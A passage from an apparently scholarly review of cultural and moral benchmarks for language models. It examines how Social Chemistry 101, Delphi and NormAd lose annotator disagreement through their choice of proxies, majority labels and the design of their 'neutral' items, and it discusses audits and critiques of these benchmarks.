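Removing COCO-LM and correcting only these contradictions changes the totals. Out of 20 benchmarks, the number that treat countries as cultures rises from 6 to 8, the number that rely on a few annotators from 16 to 17, the number that assume consensus from 6 to 7, and the number that lack context from 4 to 5. The errors therefore mostly made the benchmarks look better than their own authors described them. The corrected totals are still unreliable, because the remaining ticks may also be wrong.

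The authors also do not explain how they decided on the ticks, including whether several of them judged each benchmark separately and how they handled any disagreement. "Platform bias", for instance, could mean that a developer copied content from Reddit or recruited annotators online, and *CulturalBench* deserves the tick only on the second reading. Readers see one mark per benchmark and no record of any dispute, and the authors make much the same complaint about gold labels.

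The review still offers good questions to ask about a benchmark and a short list of benchmarks to ask them about. All six benchmarks with a tick for consensus also have one for reducing moral judgement to survey answers. If those ticks are right, developers assume agreement mostly when they test what people ought to do, which is where a majority vote is most likely to favour one side of a dispute. But even an accurate tick would show only that developers used a vote, and the review has no surveys or fieldwork showing that people disagreed on the items.

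### Scale or convenience?

AlKhamissi and colleagues do not test their claim that all six faults come from the drive for scale and numbers. Their figures give it little support, because the larger datasets do not have more faults. Social Chemistry 101, with 292,000 norms, has four ticks. Social Bias Frames, with 150,000 annotations, has two, and BLEnD has three. CDEval, MoralBench and Moral Stories have the most, with five each. This is weak evidence given the state of the table, and a developer can want comparable numbers without wanting an enormous dataset. Still, the pattern suggests that a benchmark's subject may matter at least as much as its size.

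Convenience is another possible cause. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, an earlier survey of 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024, found that none explicitly defined culture. Researchers in effect defined it by the dataset they chose. Thirty-seven of the papers used region as a stand-in for culture, and 35 used language. Of the 55 papers that used a topic such as food or political relations, 25 were about emotions and values, partly because the World Values Survey and similar surveys supplied ready-made questions.

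Researchers also borrowed their categories from Western debates about diversity, so they often included race and gender but seldom caste. Caste would be one of the first things to ask about for an item on who performs last rites in India. A developer who copied the usual demographic categories might never learn whether views on daughters' role in the rites differed by caste, even if they had plenty of money and weren't trying to build a large benchmark.

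Convenience and scale often go together, since an existing survey costs little to use and covers many countries, but they suggest different remedies. If developers use countries because that is the data they have, a free and well-documented dataset on castes, regions or religious communities could improve benchmarks without anyone giving up on numbers. Better data would help much less if developers use countries because they want comparable numbers.

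The survey accepted proxies more readily than the anthropologists would. It described measurable stand-ins as sensible because computational methods cannot study culture directly. It acknowledged that comparing one region with "the West" is sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many groups and practices as anywhere else, but considered the comparison useful for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. It recommended that researchers name their proxies openly and study how people use models in real settings, and it found no existing studies of such use.

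Practice has changed slowly since then. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications and found that most work on datasets still used standard language or country boundaries. One of their examples is tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. A benchmark with one answer for China would mark one region's habit as an error. This is variation rather than contestation, since people in one region may not care how people in the other eat it, but a national label hides both.

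The proxies also appear in annotators' instructions. *ExCAM* (2026), which presents metrics for cultural awareness, has annotators count a text as related to culture if it contains at least one demographic proxy, stated or implied. The same instructions list it as an error to assume that all members of a culture share the same beliefs. Researchers can evidently know that people within a group differ and still need the group label to decide what to examine.

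### Where the neutrality sentence came from

The claim that benchmarks look neutral while erasing dissent is less well supported than the six faults. In their preprint, AlKhamissi and colleagues cited *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies* (Blodgett, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) for it, which is a five-page outline of a three-hour introductory class. The presenters planned to show language technology researchers evaluation methods from other fields, such as field studies, laboratory studies and surveys. They mention that benchmarks can lack validity and perpetuate biases, but they do not discuss culture, dissent or the appearance of neutrality.

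One part of the class comes near the subject. Blodgett and colleagues planned to explain measurement modelling, which separates what researchers want to measure from how they measure it. For example, a cultural benchmark might be meant to measure understanding of Indian customs but actually measure agreement with five Indians. A critic can use this distinction to question the benchmark's construct validity, arguing that the score doesn't measure what it is named for. That argument leaves open whether anyone mistakes the score for a neutral one.

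The presenters may have made the stronger point aloud, or AlKhamissi and colleagues may have had a different work in mind. The published version omits the sentence, and its table could not support the point either, because no column covers how developers describe their scores or how companies and journalists use them. A critic has to look instead at what developers and users write about particular benchmarks.

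Some developers are aware of the limits of their work. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) read the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Nationality was a proxy for culture in 36% of the papers. In 28%, or about 16 papers, researchers warned that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group, and in 12% they warned that their data did not reflect change over time. These warnings do not measure how much disagreement a dataset lost, and Zhou and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration, not a full survey. But a developer who prints such a warning is not presenting the score as complete. Any mistaken impression that it is complete would have to come from people who see the score but skip the limitations section, or from the many papers without a warning.

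### What people say about a culture

Zhou and colleagues also make their own argument about where cultural "facts" come from, based on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people create identities through speech and behavior. A central idea is indexicality, the process by which a word or habit comes to point to a social meaning. For example, someone who calls a fizzy drink "pop" may reveal that they are from the American Midwest. Once other people notice the pattern and remark that Midwesterners say "pop", the remark itself becomes cultural knowledge and can outlast the habit.

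Their example of an outdated image that survives is Pittsburgh's. People describe its residents as unpretentious and fond of sports. That image comes from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A program that collected statements about Pittsburgh would pick up the old image, and an annotator who lives elsewhere might well confirm it.

Several research teams have built datasets by searching the internet for statements of the form "in this group, people accept that belief". Zhou and colleagues argue that such datasets can only contain stereotypes, which the linguist William Labov defined as forms that people comment on. A post about culture shock, for example, records what surprised the writer. It may be accurate, but it is mainly evidence of how the writer sees the group. The datasets will also miss customs that nobody finds worth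 mentioning.

This argument is strong for text that people write about groups, but weaker for surveys in which people speak for themselves. The Pew respondents who said that sons and daughters should share responsibility for last rites were giving their own opinion, and nobody could have predicted their number from a stereotype of Indians. A benchmark can collect either kind of answer, depending on its instructions. An annotator asked "what do people in your country do?" reports an impression of the country, which may include a stereotype, while one asked "what did your family do?" reports a practice. Five annotators could agree perfectly on the first question and differ on the second.

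Agreement can also hide a dispute about who may claim an identity. Zhou and colleagues retell an exchange that the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton recorded between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at. Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Both girls treat Spanish as a sign of being Mexican, but Patricia disputes Lupe's right to use it. If a developer asked them whether speaking Spanish mattered to being Mexican, both might answer yes. The item would then pass any consensus filter, and releasing every vote would not reveal their disagreement.

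Zhou and colleagues therefore want researchers to study sequences of conversation in which people suggest, enforce or reject a norm. They propose using online comment threads, where votes and the labels that users attach to their names give some of the context. Threads still provide much less detail than fieldwork, and their participants are the online population that AlKhamissi and colleagues worry about. But unlike multiple-choice questions, threads can preserve replies to a claim.

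### Mapping controversy or making smaller claims

AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of building a benchmark, from defining the problem to judging the results. They would keep nationality as one layer of identity among several. They would also have developers compare how people use an idea such as kinship in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. Annotators could use continuous scales, tell stories and record dissent. Community members would help write the scenarios and check the scoring rules.

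Their most distinctive proposal is "mapping controversy", or recording where people disagree and allowing an item more than one correct answer. For the item on last rites, developers would keep the minority's answers along with each annotator's reasons. They would repeat the exercise after some years to see whether opinions had changed, and publish information about the institutions and power relations behind the annotation. Community members would help decide which disagreements mattered enough to include.

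The proposal addresses erasure directly, but it is incomplete. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not specify how to score a model's answer to a disputed item, or how to tell a real dispute from a badly worded question. The model might have to name both views, estimate how many people hold each, or explain the reasons, which are different abilities. Collecting annotators' reasons would help distinguish real disputes from bad wording, though it would cost more than collecting only their multiple-choice answers.

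Letting the community choose the disputes is also difficult because someone has to speak for the community. Religious leaders might regard the role of daughters at a funeral as settled, while a woman who had lit her father's pyre would not. If developers consulted only the people who usually represent the group, they could lose the disagreement they meant to preserve. They would need to ask dissenters which disputes matter, and may have to find those dissenters outside the organisations that offer to help.

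Zhou and colleagues doubt that anyone can soon build a model with general cultural competence. They suggest that developers aim for localisation, the smaller goal of adapting a particular product to a stated audience. For example, a shopping agent should not buy food that breaks its user's religious rules, and a recipe app can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health service may do better to ask patients about their beliefs than to guess them from nationality, and for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than differences between countries.

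A localised test would be easier to defend than a score for "cultural competence", because it would be named for its product, audience and task. It would be less likely to create an illusion of neutrality, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent erasure. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a website that offers its pages in "Spanish" rarely lets users choose a regional variety. They think developers should make that choice openly, which would at least allow speakers of other varieties to object, though they would still be reading a variety that isn't their own.

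## Majority judgement as moral truth: Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi

AlKhamissi and colleagues list Social Chemistry 101 among the six benchmarks that use majority votes as correct answers. That description doesn't fit well, since nobody voted on most of the dataset. But the dataset is a good test of their larger argument, because its developers asked annotators to record how disputed each norm was. A year later, several of its developers used it to train Delphi, a system that the public could ask whether an action was right or wrong.

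### From a Reddit title to a rule

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) set out to describe everyday norms by collecting them from ordinary people. They began with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Another 30,000 were sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby. Users of r/AmITheAsshole vote on who was in the wrong, but the researchers did not use those votes, so the dataset lost one record of disagreement before annotation began.

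Crowd workers then wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, as though explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers could skip any situation they marked as disturbing or controversial.

One of the situations came from someone who wanted to uninvite a friend, or perhaps an ex-friend, from a wedding for insulting the marriage. According to one of the resulting rules, it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation if the guest is no longer a friend. According to another, telling people they can't come after inviting them is "tacky". These rules support different sides of the dispute, so this step preserved the disagreement. Forbes and colleagues wanted such conflicts, which they considered key ingredients of moral dilemmas.

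Next, a worker (usually not the one who wrote the rule) labelled it. For the "tacky" rule, this worker would write out the action and the judgement separately, then record whether the action was legal, how much cultural pressure people felt about it, and which moral concerns it touched, such as fairness or loyalty. The worker also rated the action on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

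On that scale, workers had to record the judgement in the rule, not their own. Someone who saw nothing wrong with withdrawing the invitation would presumably still mark it "bad", because whoever wrote the rule had called it tacky. Workers could register dissent only through a separate label, anticipated agreement, for which they estimated what portion of people agreed: under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, or over 90%. The instructions described the middle choice as "controversial" and gave "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example. Forbes and colleagues explained that this let them keep controversial opinions in the dataset while marking them as such.

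This was a thoughtful design for 2020, but the agreement label is usually one person's guess at how many people agree with the rule. The researchers collected 365,000 breakdowns for 292,000 rules, so at least three-quarters of the rules had only one. They also had 50 workers judge each of 400 rules, and found that women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to expect somewhat more agreement.

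Only 137 workers took part, an average of more than 2,000 rules each. Of the workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues wrote that the dataset covered English-speaking cultures in North America and that norms elsewhere might differ.

### Who kept the agreement label

Later researchers tended to keep the label if they were studying disagreement. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) used individual annotators' ratings of how many people would agree. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked language models a similar question and measured how far their answers were from the annotators'.

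*Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) also used the label, to study disagreement among annotators. It describes five workers judging each rule, but this can be true of only part of the dataset. If all five workers choose "about 50%", they agree that the rule is controversial, but a measure of how much their answers differ will class it as undisputed.

Researchers who wanted right answers had less need for the agreement label. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for responsible language models, sorted each judgement into good, okay or bad based on its wording. A rule that half the country would reject then looks the same as one that nearly everyone accepts.

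Some disagreement never entered the dataset. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations had few rules, and that most of those had rules on only one side of the dispute. The researchers wanted rules on both sides, so they created the missing ones by replacing judgement words with their opposites. Asking workers for several distinct ideas was evidently not enough to get opposing ones.

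### How Delphi turned rules into verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined Social Chemistry 101 with four other datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples. About 87% came from Social Chemistry. The team rephrased its rules in several ways, producing roughly five examples per rule, so the 1.7 million figure greatly overstates how many judgements people had made.

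This processing turns the action in the "tacky" rule into an example with the label "negative" and the answer "it's tacky". The team could present it again as a question, and again with the wedding situation attached. They also turned rules into statements for the model to accept or reject, and used a program to reverse the judgement. If the program produced "It's polite to tell people they can't come after inviting them", the right answer would be "No, it's tacky", and the opposite of one worker's opinion would count as an error.

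Jiang and colleagues list the parts of Social Chemistry they used for training: the action, the situation, the judgement in words, its place on the scale from bad to good, and the full rule. They do not list anticipated agreement, and without it a model has no direct way to learn that a judgement came from a rule annotators considered controversial.

The team kept the crowd workers' judgements unchanged instead of keeping only the most common answer, so the data could include both the "reasonable" rule and the "tacky" rule. But each would be treated as the correct answer to a separate question. A user who entered a version of the wedding quarrel might get either judgement, depending on how they worded it.

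To build Delphi, the team trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on these examples. Such a model learns which judgements are likely for which descriptions, and its output for a new action draws on judgements of similar ones. The result is something like a majority view, although no one has counted votes. In principle, the model's probabilities could show that an action attracts several different judgements, but Delphi gave the user only one, such as "it's rude".

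### What 92.8% meant

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". Their more detailed results, on examples the model had not seen in training, are less uniform. The comparison here is with GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an action good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
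| Label an action bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Accept or reject a stated rule | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge an action in words, rated by people | 91.2% | 83.9% | not applicable |
| Accept or reject a rule in words, rated by people | 94.3% | 81.6% | not applicable |

The 92.8% is the average of the two scores based on human ratings. For both, three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible and the majority decided, so an answer that one of them rejected could still count as fully correct. "Plausible" is also a looser standard than "correct", since two opposite answers to a hard question may both be plausible.

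Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's 92.8% with a score of 60.2% for GPT-3 given no examples. But the 60.2% is an average of two label scores, so the comparison mixes different measures. When people rated its answers, GPT-3 given 30 examples averaged 82.8%. Delphi was still clearly better, but its lead was 10 points rather than 33.

The 98% score for accepting or rejecting rules is some evidence in the team's favour. If workers had often written flatly contradictory rules about the same action, no model could have scored that high. Much of everyday morality probably is this uncontroversial. However, a program generated the reversed rules, and the model may have done well partly by detecting which version sounded human-written.

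### The public tries it

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021, and it eventually received over four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute initially billed it as a "moral machine", and visitors soon found ways to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Other answers were merely odd, such as that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

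Journalists described the system much as its interface presented it. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reported that scientists had taught software to make "moral pronouncements", including that becoming a robot is bad but becoming a cyborg is acceptable. Discover Magazine's headline, *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, presented a score for plausible answers about mostly everyday situations as a score for moral dilemmas. The article itself discussed the system's limitations, including its trouble with unlawful actions.

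### The case against averaging

Delphi's first critics, a group of linguists and computer scientists, responded within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They developed the argument the next year in a conference paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). There they accept for the sake of argument that the Norm Bank might be a representative sample of people's judgements, and so could be useful for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right. But Delphi gives judgements on new situations rather than reporting what people believe, and they argue that giving a moral judgement is always normative, meaning that it prescribes how things ought to be.

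In a well-known contest, the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a single weight that anyone could check on a scale. Talat and colleagues also argue that moral questions have no such answer. A system that treats the average opinion as correct will repeat whatever prejudices most people hold. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which a majority shares in some parts of Europe.

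Talat and colleagues also argue that societies change their moral views through dissent. Opponents of slavery once disagreed with the prevailing opinion, and a model trained on the judgements of the time would have labelled their view wrong and given them nobody to argue with. The crowd workers don't control how the model uses their answers, and the model can't defend its own, so the resulting "common sense" is one that "no one individual holds or is accountable for". Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy" and consider such systems unsafe however accurate they are.

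Some of this criticism goes too far. Many people do think it is rude to ignore a friend's call, and would say so if challenged. The objection matters most where people are divided or where a majority is prejudiced. A system can also predict moral opinion without prescribing it. A reader can accept the prediction "Most American crowd workers would call this rude" and still think the crowd workers are wrong, whereas accepting "It's rude" means agreeing with them.

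Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to build in specific safety features, as car makers fit seat belts without teaching the car ethics. That advice works better for a car than for a chatbot that people ask about their weddings, because refusing to answer, listing several views and giving a verdict all involve a choice about what to tell them.

### The Delphi team's reply

Talat and colleagues had complained that the original Delphi paper reflected almost entirely the perspectives of computer scientists. The philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote the revised version, in which Jiang and colleagues insist that their aim is strictly descriptive and that they do not endorse particular judgements in the Norm Bank. They base the method on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that studying many people's judgements of particular cases could reveal shared moral principles. They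 argue that working upwards from examples keeps scientists from imposing principles of their own.

Rawls's views do not fit this approach well. He wanted the considered judgements of competent people, which is a high standard for workers labelling Reddit titles. He also later held, as the team acknowledge, that principles of justice must be able to correct common opinion.

The published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, is more careful. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, who they say were mainly educated, white crowd workers. They now present the 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi matched crowd workers' labels, a smaller claim than "correct", although the underlying test still measured plausibility. They add that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should behave.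 They concede that complete "value neutrality" may be impossible, but say their method comes as close to it as it can, which they count as a strong advantage.

That advantage is smaller than it seems because, although the researchers did not write the rules, they chose the forums, the workers, the labels and which labels to leave out. Leaving out the label for anticipated agreement favoured the person who wrote a rule over everyone who would have disputed it.

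The team's own tests also show that they wanted Delphi to do more than describe people's views. They checked whether it affirmed 38 human rights for 213 kinds of people, such as poor people and people from North Korea, and counted every failure as bias. It failed in 1.3% of cases, and in 0.7% after they retrained it with extra data on such subjects. If Delphi were only meant to predict what crowd workers think, a prejudiced answer could be accurate, so calling it an error requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. The researchers were right to apply one, but in doing so they conceded much of what Talat and colleagues had argued about averages.

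Jiang and colleagues' only direct answer to the critique is brief. They cite it for the view that morality is so individual that teaching it to machines is "a fool's errand", and respond with research showing that societies share many moral norms. This misses the point Talat and colleagues had made, which was that ethics is a social process that depends on debate. Evidence that people agree about murder does not establish who may speak for them when they disagree.

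### Where the disagreement went

The critics who say the 2021 system presented opinion as ethics have the better case. The team said from the start that they were describing people's judgements, but they also spoke of correct answers and a "moral textbook", and had the model predict what "general society" thinks from rules that 137 people had written. Most users saw only the website, where a prediction about crowd workers looked exactly like a moral verdict. This is a fairly clear case of an illusion of neutrality, and the researchers' stated intentions did little to prevent it. The 2025 paper corrects most of the team's earlier description of the system.

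The loss of disagreement is harder to attribute to one step. Some was lost during collection, because the Reddit votes went unused, the workers came from a narrow group, and some situations had rules on only one side. But collection also preserved conflicting rules and a rough estimate of how disputed each one was. The most avoidable loss came when the Delphi team prepared the training data, because those estimates were already available. The interface then removed the remaining disagreement by returning a single judgement. A version of Delphi trained on the agreement label could have shown users that Americans would probably disagree about the wedding invitation, although that forecast would still have rested mostly on single guesses by crowd workers.

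Some of the people involved moved towards pluralism. Taylor Sorensen, a co-author of the 2025 paper, was the first author of Value Kaleidoscope, one of the datasets that AlKhamissi and colleagues credit with progress in that direction.

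## Etiquette by country: NormAd and its "neutral" label

Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi relied on crowd workers in the United States. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can judge behaviour by the standards of 75 countries. They gave a model a short story, such as one in which somebody eats with the left hand in India, and asked whether the action was socially acceptable, rather than asking about the custom directly. They regard this as a test of adaptability, because the model has to apply a custom as well as know it.

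NormAd's gold labels come from a website that gives advice to Australians, and a language model turned that advice into stories. Most disagreement within a country therefore disappeared before any annotator saw an item. Nobody voted on the labels, although AlKhamissi and colleagues list NormAd among the benchmarks that use majority votes as correct answers.

### Advice for Australians

The website is the Cultural Atlas, which the Australian public broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and the state agency Multicultural NSW created in 2016. According to its *About* page, it aims to improve social cohesion in Australia by informing the public about other cultures' customs. According to its *FAQ*, its profiles cover the largest migrant populations in the 2016 Australian census, and new ones appear roughly in order of population size. NormAd's list of countries therefore reflects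 migration to Australia, which makes sense for the Atlas but is an odd way to sample the world.

According to the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* page, researchers write a profile by consulting published sources and interviewing people from the community. They then revise the text and have community members and academics review it. SBS approves the final version, and researchers read every comment the public sends afterwards. This is more careful than a quick vote among five crowd workers, and Rao and colleagues chose the Atlas largely because of this process.

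NormAd also describes the Cultural Atlas's interviews as global, whereas the Atlas's editors say they work mainly with people in Australia. The editors acknowledge that migrants who settled decades ago may understand their country of origin differently from people who live there now. Someone who left Egypt in 1985, for example, may remember customs that people in Cairo have since dropped.

Rao and colleagues concede that the Atlas "only captures the dominant cultural narrative present in each country". This is mostly right. The Atlas's editors aim to describe dominant practices and consider it beyond their scope to profile every minority, but they give extra attention to a minority religion if many of its followers have moved to Australia. The selection therefore favours customs that an Australian is likely to encounter, which are usually but not always the majority's.

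The editors warn readers not to use a profile to predict how an individual will behave, and they describe culture as "deeply subjective and constantly evolving". These warnings appear on the website but not in NormAd's stories or labels.

### From advice to a story

Rao and colleagues sorted the Atlas's etiquette advice into basic manners, eating, visiting and gifts. For each country and topic, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write nine stories of up to five sentences, three for each of the labels yes, no and neutral. Someone follows a local custom in a "yes" story and breaks one in a "no" story. GPT-4 also wrote a rule of thumb for each story and named a more abstract value behind the rule.

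Two of the instructions to GPT-4 limited which customs could enter the benchmark. One defined a rule of thumb as an action "appropriate in the above country's culture, but inappropriate in other cultures". This definition favours exotic customs, a bias Keesing complained about in anthropology.

The other instruction told GPT-4 to avoid actions that involve discrimination or inequality. This is a understandable way to avoid rewarding a model for endorsing discrimination, but it may also have removed some of the most disputed customs before the researchers chose a single answer for the rest. For example, it would probably have excluded a rule that only sons perform a parent's last rites, and the Pew survey shows that Indians disagree about that rule.

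One of the resulting stories takes place at a dinner party. Michael eagerly finishes everything on his plate to show his friend Tom how much he enjoyed the meal. The country is Egypt and the gold label is "no". Models face the same story at three levels of context:

| Level | What the model receives with the story | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | Leave a little food on the plate to signify abundance and show appreciation | That Michael broke the rule |
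| Value and country | Respect and appreciation for the host's effort; Egypt | How a guest in Egypt shows appreciation |
| Country | Egypt | The custom itself |

If the prompt includes the rule, the item tests reading comprehension. Including the value helps less than it seems to, because Michael finished his food to show appreciation. If the prompt gives only the country, the model needs to know the custom. At every level, an Egyptian who thinks an empty plate is fine among friends would get the item wrong unless they set their own opinion aside.

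The method can accommodate norms that its answer key leaves out. A family that likes guests to finish their food could supply that as the rule, and a model that handled rules well should then label Michael's behavior acceptable. Rao and colleagues suggest letting users specify their own norms in a future version. This would help dissenters who state their rule, but not those whose chatbot is given only their country.

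The researchers had people check the data, mostly for consistency. For each of 300 stories, three crowd workers judged whether the rule followed from the Atlas and whether the label followed from the story and the rule. The workers came from the United States, Mexico and India, whatever country the story was about. They could catch GPT-4 misreading the Atlas, but the checks did not test whether people in Egypt accepted the Atlas's advice.

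In a much smaller test, three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea answered 12 items about their own country, given the country and the value. Their majority answers matched the gold labels about 92% of the time. But among the Indian students, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.24. Three students and 12 items are too few to show that Indians dispute these customs. Still, Rao and colleagues used the majority vote to report human accuracy and gave the disagreement only as a reliability statistic.

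### A label for irrelevance

The neutral label marks stories to which a country's rule is irrelevant, rather than disagreement about the rule. To make a neutral story, Rao and colleagues took customs from outside the country's cluster on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by historical heritage and residents' answers to the World Values Survey. They told GPT-4 to write a story about a completely different rule, so that the correct answer would be "Irrelevant". In one example, Alex shares his lunch with an unexpected visitor, while the rule for Mexico is that it is okay to compliment food regardless of personal taste.

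A model being tested has to express this by choosing "Neither", which the original prompt does not explain. NormAd has no label for disagreement among people in a country. If the model chooses "Neither" for Michael because it thinks Egyptians would be divided, it gets the item wrong. If it chooses "Neither" for Alex because it thinks Mexicans would be divided, it gets the item right for the wrong reason.

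*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) audits the benchmark using a corrected release of 2,615 stories, of which 943 are labeled yes, 875 no and 797 neutral. The audit covered five small models that anyone can download and two stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

They argue that NormAd's single question combines two decisions, which they call applicability (whether a norm applies to the action) and conformity (whether the action follows the norm). They therefore also tested each separately. For applicability, models said whether the rule or the country's norms had any bearing on the action. For conformity, models had to answer yes or no, and they counted only the 1,818 stories labeled yes or no.

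Singh and colleagues scored both tests with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For applicability, sensitivity is the share of neutral stories that a model correctly calls irrelevant, and specificity is the share of other stories that it correctly calls relevant. A perfect model scores 1. A model that calls everything irrelevant scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as guessing would on average. For conformity, J uses the shares of "yes" and "no" stories that the model answers correctly.

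| Mean of seven models | Rule of thumb | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all stories | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Share of "yes" stories correct | 0.921 | 0.821 | 0.862 |
| Share of "no" stories correct | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.657 |
| Share of neutral stories correct (neutral recall) | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Applicability (J) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity (J) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

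Accuracy falls as the context shrinks, and the neutral stories account for much of the fall. For example, in one neutral story Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is about dressing neatly, which is irrelevant to the story, and GPT-5.6 answered "neither" when it had the rule. At the country level, the model receives only the story and the word "Peru", and nobody could tell from these that the missing rule was about clothes. There GPT-5.6 answered "no", which might be a reasonable judgement about arriving early but counts as an error.

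The near-zero score for applicability doesn't show that models lack an ability either. Without the rule, the question becomes whether Peru's norms have any bearing on how Maria treats her host. They surely do, so a well-informed Peruvian would probably be marked wrong too.

Given only the country, Gemini knew nearly all the customs in the test, but its overall accuracy was 65.3%, which could mislead readers into thinking it knows little about foreign manners. It correctly judged 96% of the "yes" stories and 91% of the "no" stories, but none of the neutral ones. Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the benchmark, so a model that knew every custom in it but never chose "neither" could score at most 69.5%.

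Defining "neither" in the prompt helps mainly when the prompt also gives a rule to check. With a rule shown, an extra sentence telling models to choose "neither" if the rule did not apply raised neutral recall from 0.47 to 0.80. A similar sentence about the country's norms raised neutral recall only from 0.05 to 0.17 when no rule was shown. In both cases the models also got more of the "yes" and "no" stories wrong.

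Asking two separate questions worked well for the commercial models but not for the small ones. When shown the rule, the small models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant if a character broke it than if a character followed it. They evidently confused "this rule does not apply" with "this behaviour is wrong". Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting applicability and conformity separately, along with the size of this confusion.

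The audit makes a good case that NormAd's overall score has poor construct validity at the country level. The score is meant to measure cultural adaptability, but it partly measures whether a model can guess how the researchers built the neutral stories. The scores for "yes" and "no" stories are more useful. They still fall when models have to supply the custom themselves, probably because the models don't know it. Rao and colleagues also found that the best models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, which a single total would have hidden.

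But the audit can't show whether the labels are fair to dissenters, because Singh and colleagues collected no new answers from people. In one "no" story set in the United Kingdom, Alice confirms a time with her host and arrives ten minutes late. If a model given only the country accepts this, the audit counts a missed violation. The model may lack information about British punctuality, or its answer may match the view of the many Britons who wouldn't mind. Gemini's high marks suggest that most labels match what people have written about these countries, but etiquette guides may all leave out the same people.

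### Asking people about the same customs

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea asked people about some of NormAd's customs in *Whose Norms?* (June 2026). Their dataset, PACT, turns items from NormAd and another benchmark, CultureAtlas, into conflicts between a local norm and a personal preference.

*No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces CultureAtlas, a dataset unrelated to the Cultural Atlas. Its true items are statements about customs collected from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones. It covers more than 10,000 cities and 2,557 ethnic and linguistic groups, so it handles variation within a country much better than NormAd does. For example, it can distinguish Beijing's customs for giving red envelopes at Chinese New Year from Guangdong's.

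Fung and colleagues' dataset handles disagreement less well. They chose Wikipedia partly because its editors "strip away controversies until common ground is reached", which in effect filters for consensus before anyone writes an item. A Wikipedia article can still describe a dispute, but the dataset breaks articles into separate statements that are either true or false. Dividing people into smaller groups shows more accurately who does what, but the dataset still gives only one answer about red envelopes for a Guangdong family whose members disagree about them.

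For PACT, Borah and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write a plausible preference that conflicted with each norm. In one item, a friend waves the main character ahead in a queue at a Brazilian market. The norm is to put the social connection first, but the character prefers to respect the order of the queue. The researchers combined 6,640 situations with different ages, genders and countries to make 318,720 items. Models choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, and neither choice counts as correct. Mistral allowed the preference less than 1% of the time, while Llama allowed it in 34% of the items from CultureAtlas and 45% of those from NormAd.

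The human study used 63 scenarios, all from NormAd. Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person judged seven scenarios, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one, and said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgements. Two answers per scenario from 200 people would give only 2,800, so the total probably includes some of the ratings participants also gave.

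Agreement here means the share of people in a group who chose the more common answer. It was lowest when people judged their own country:

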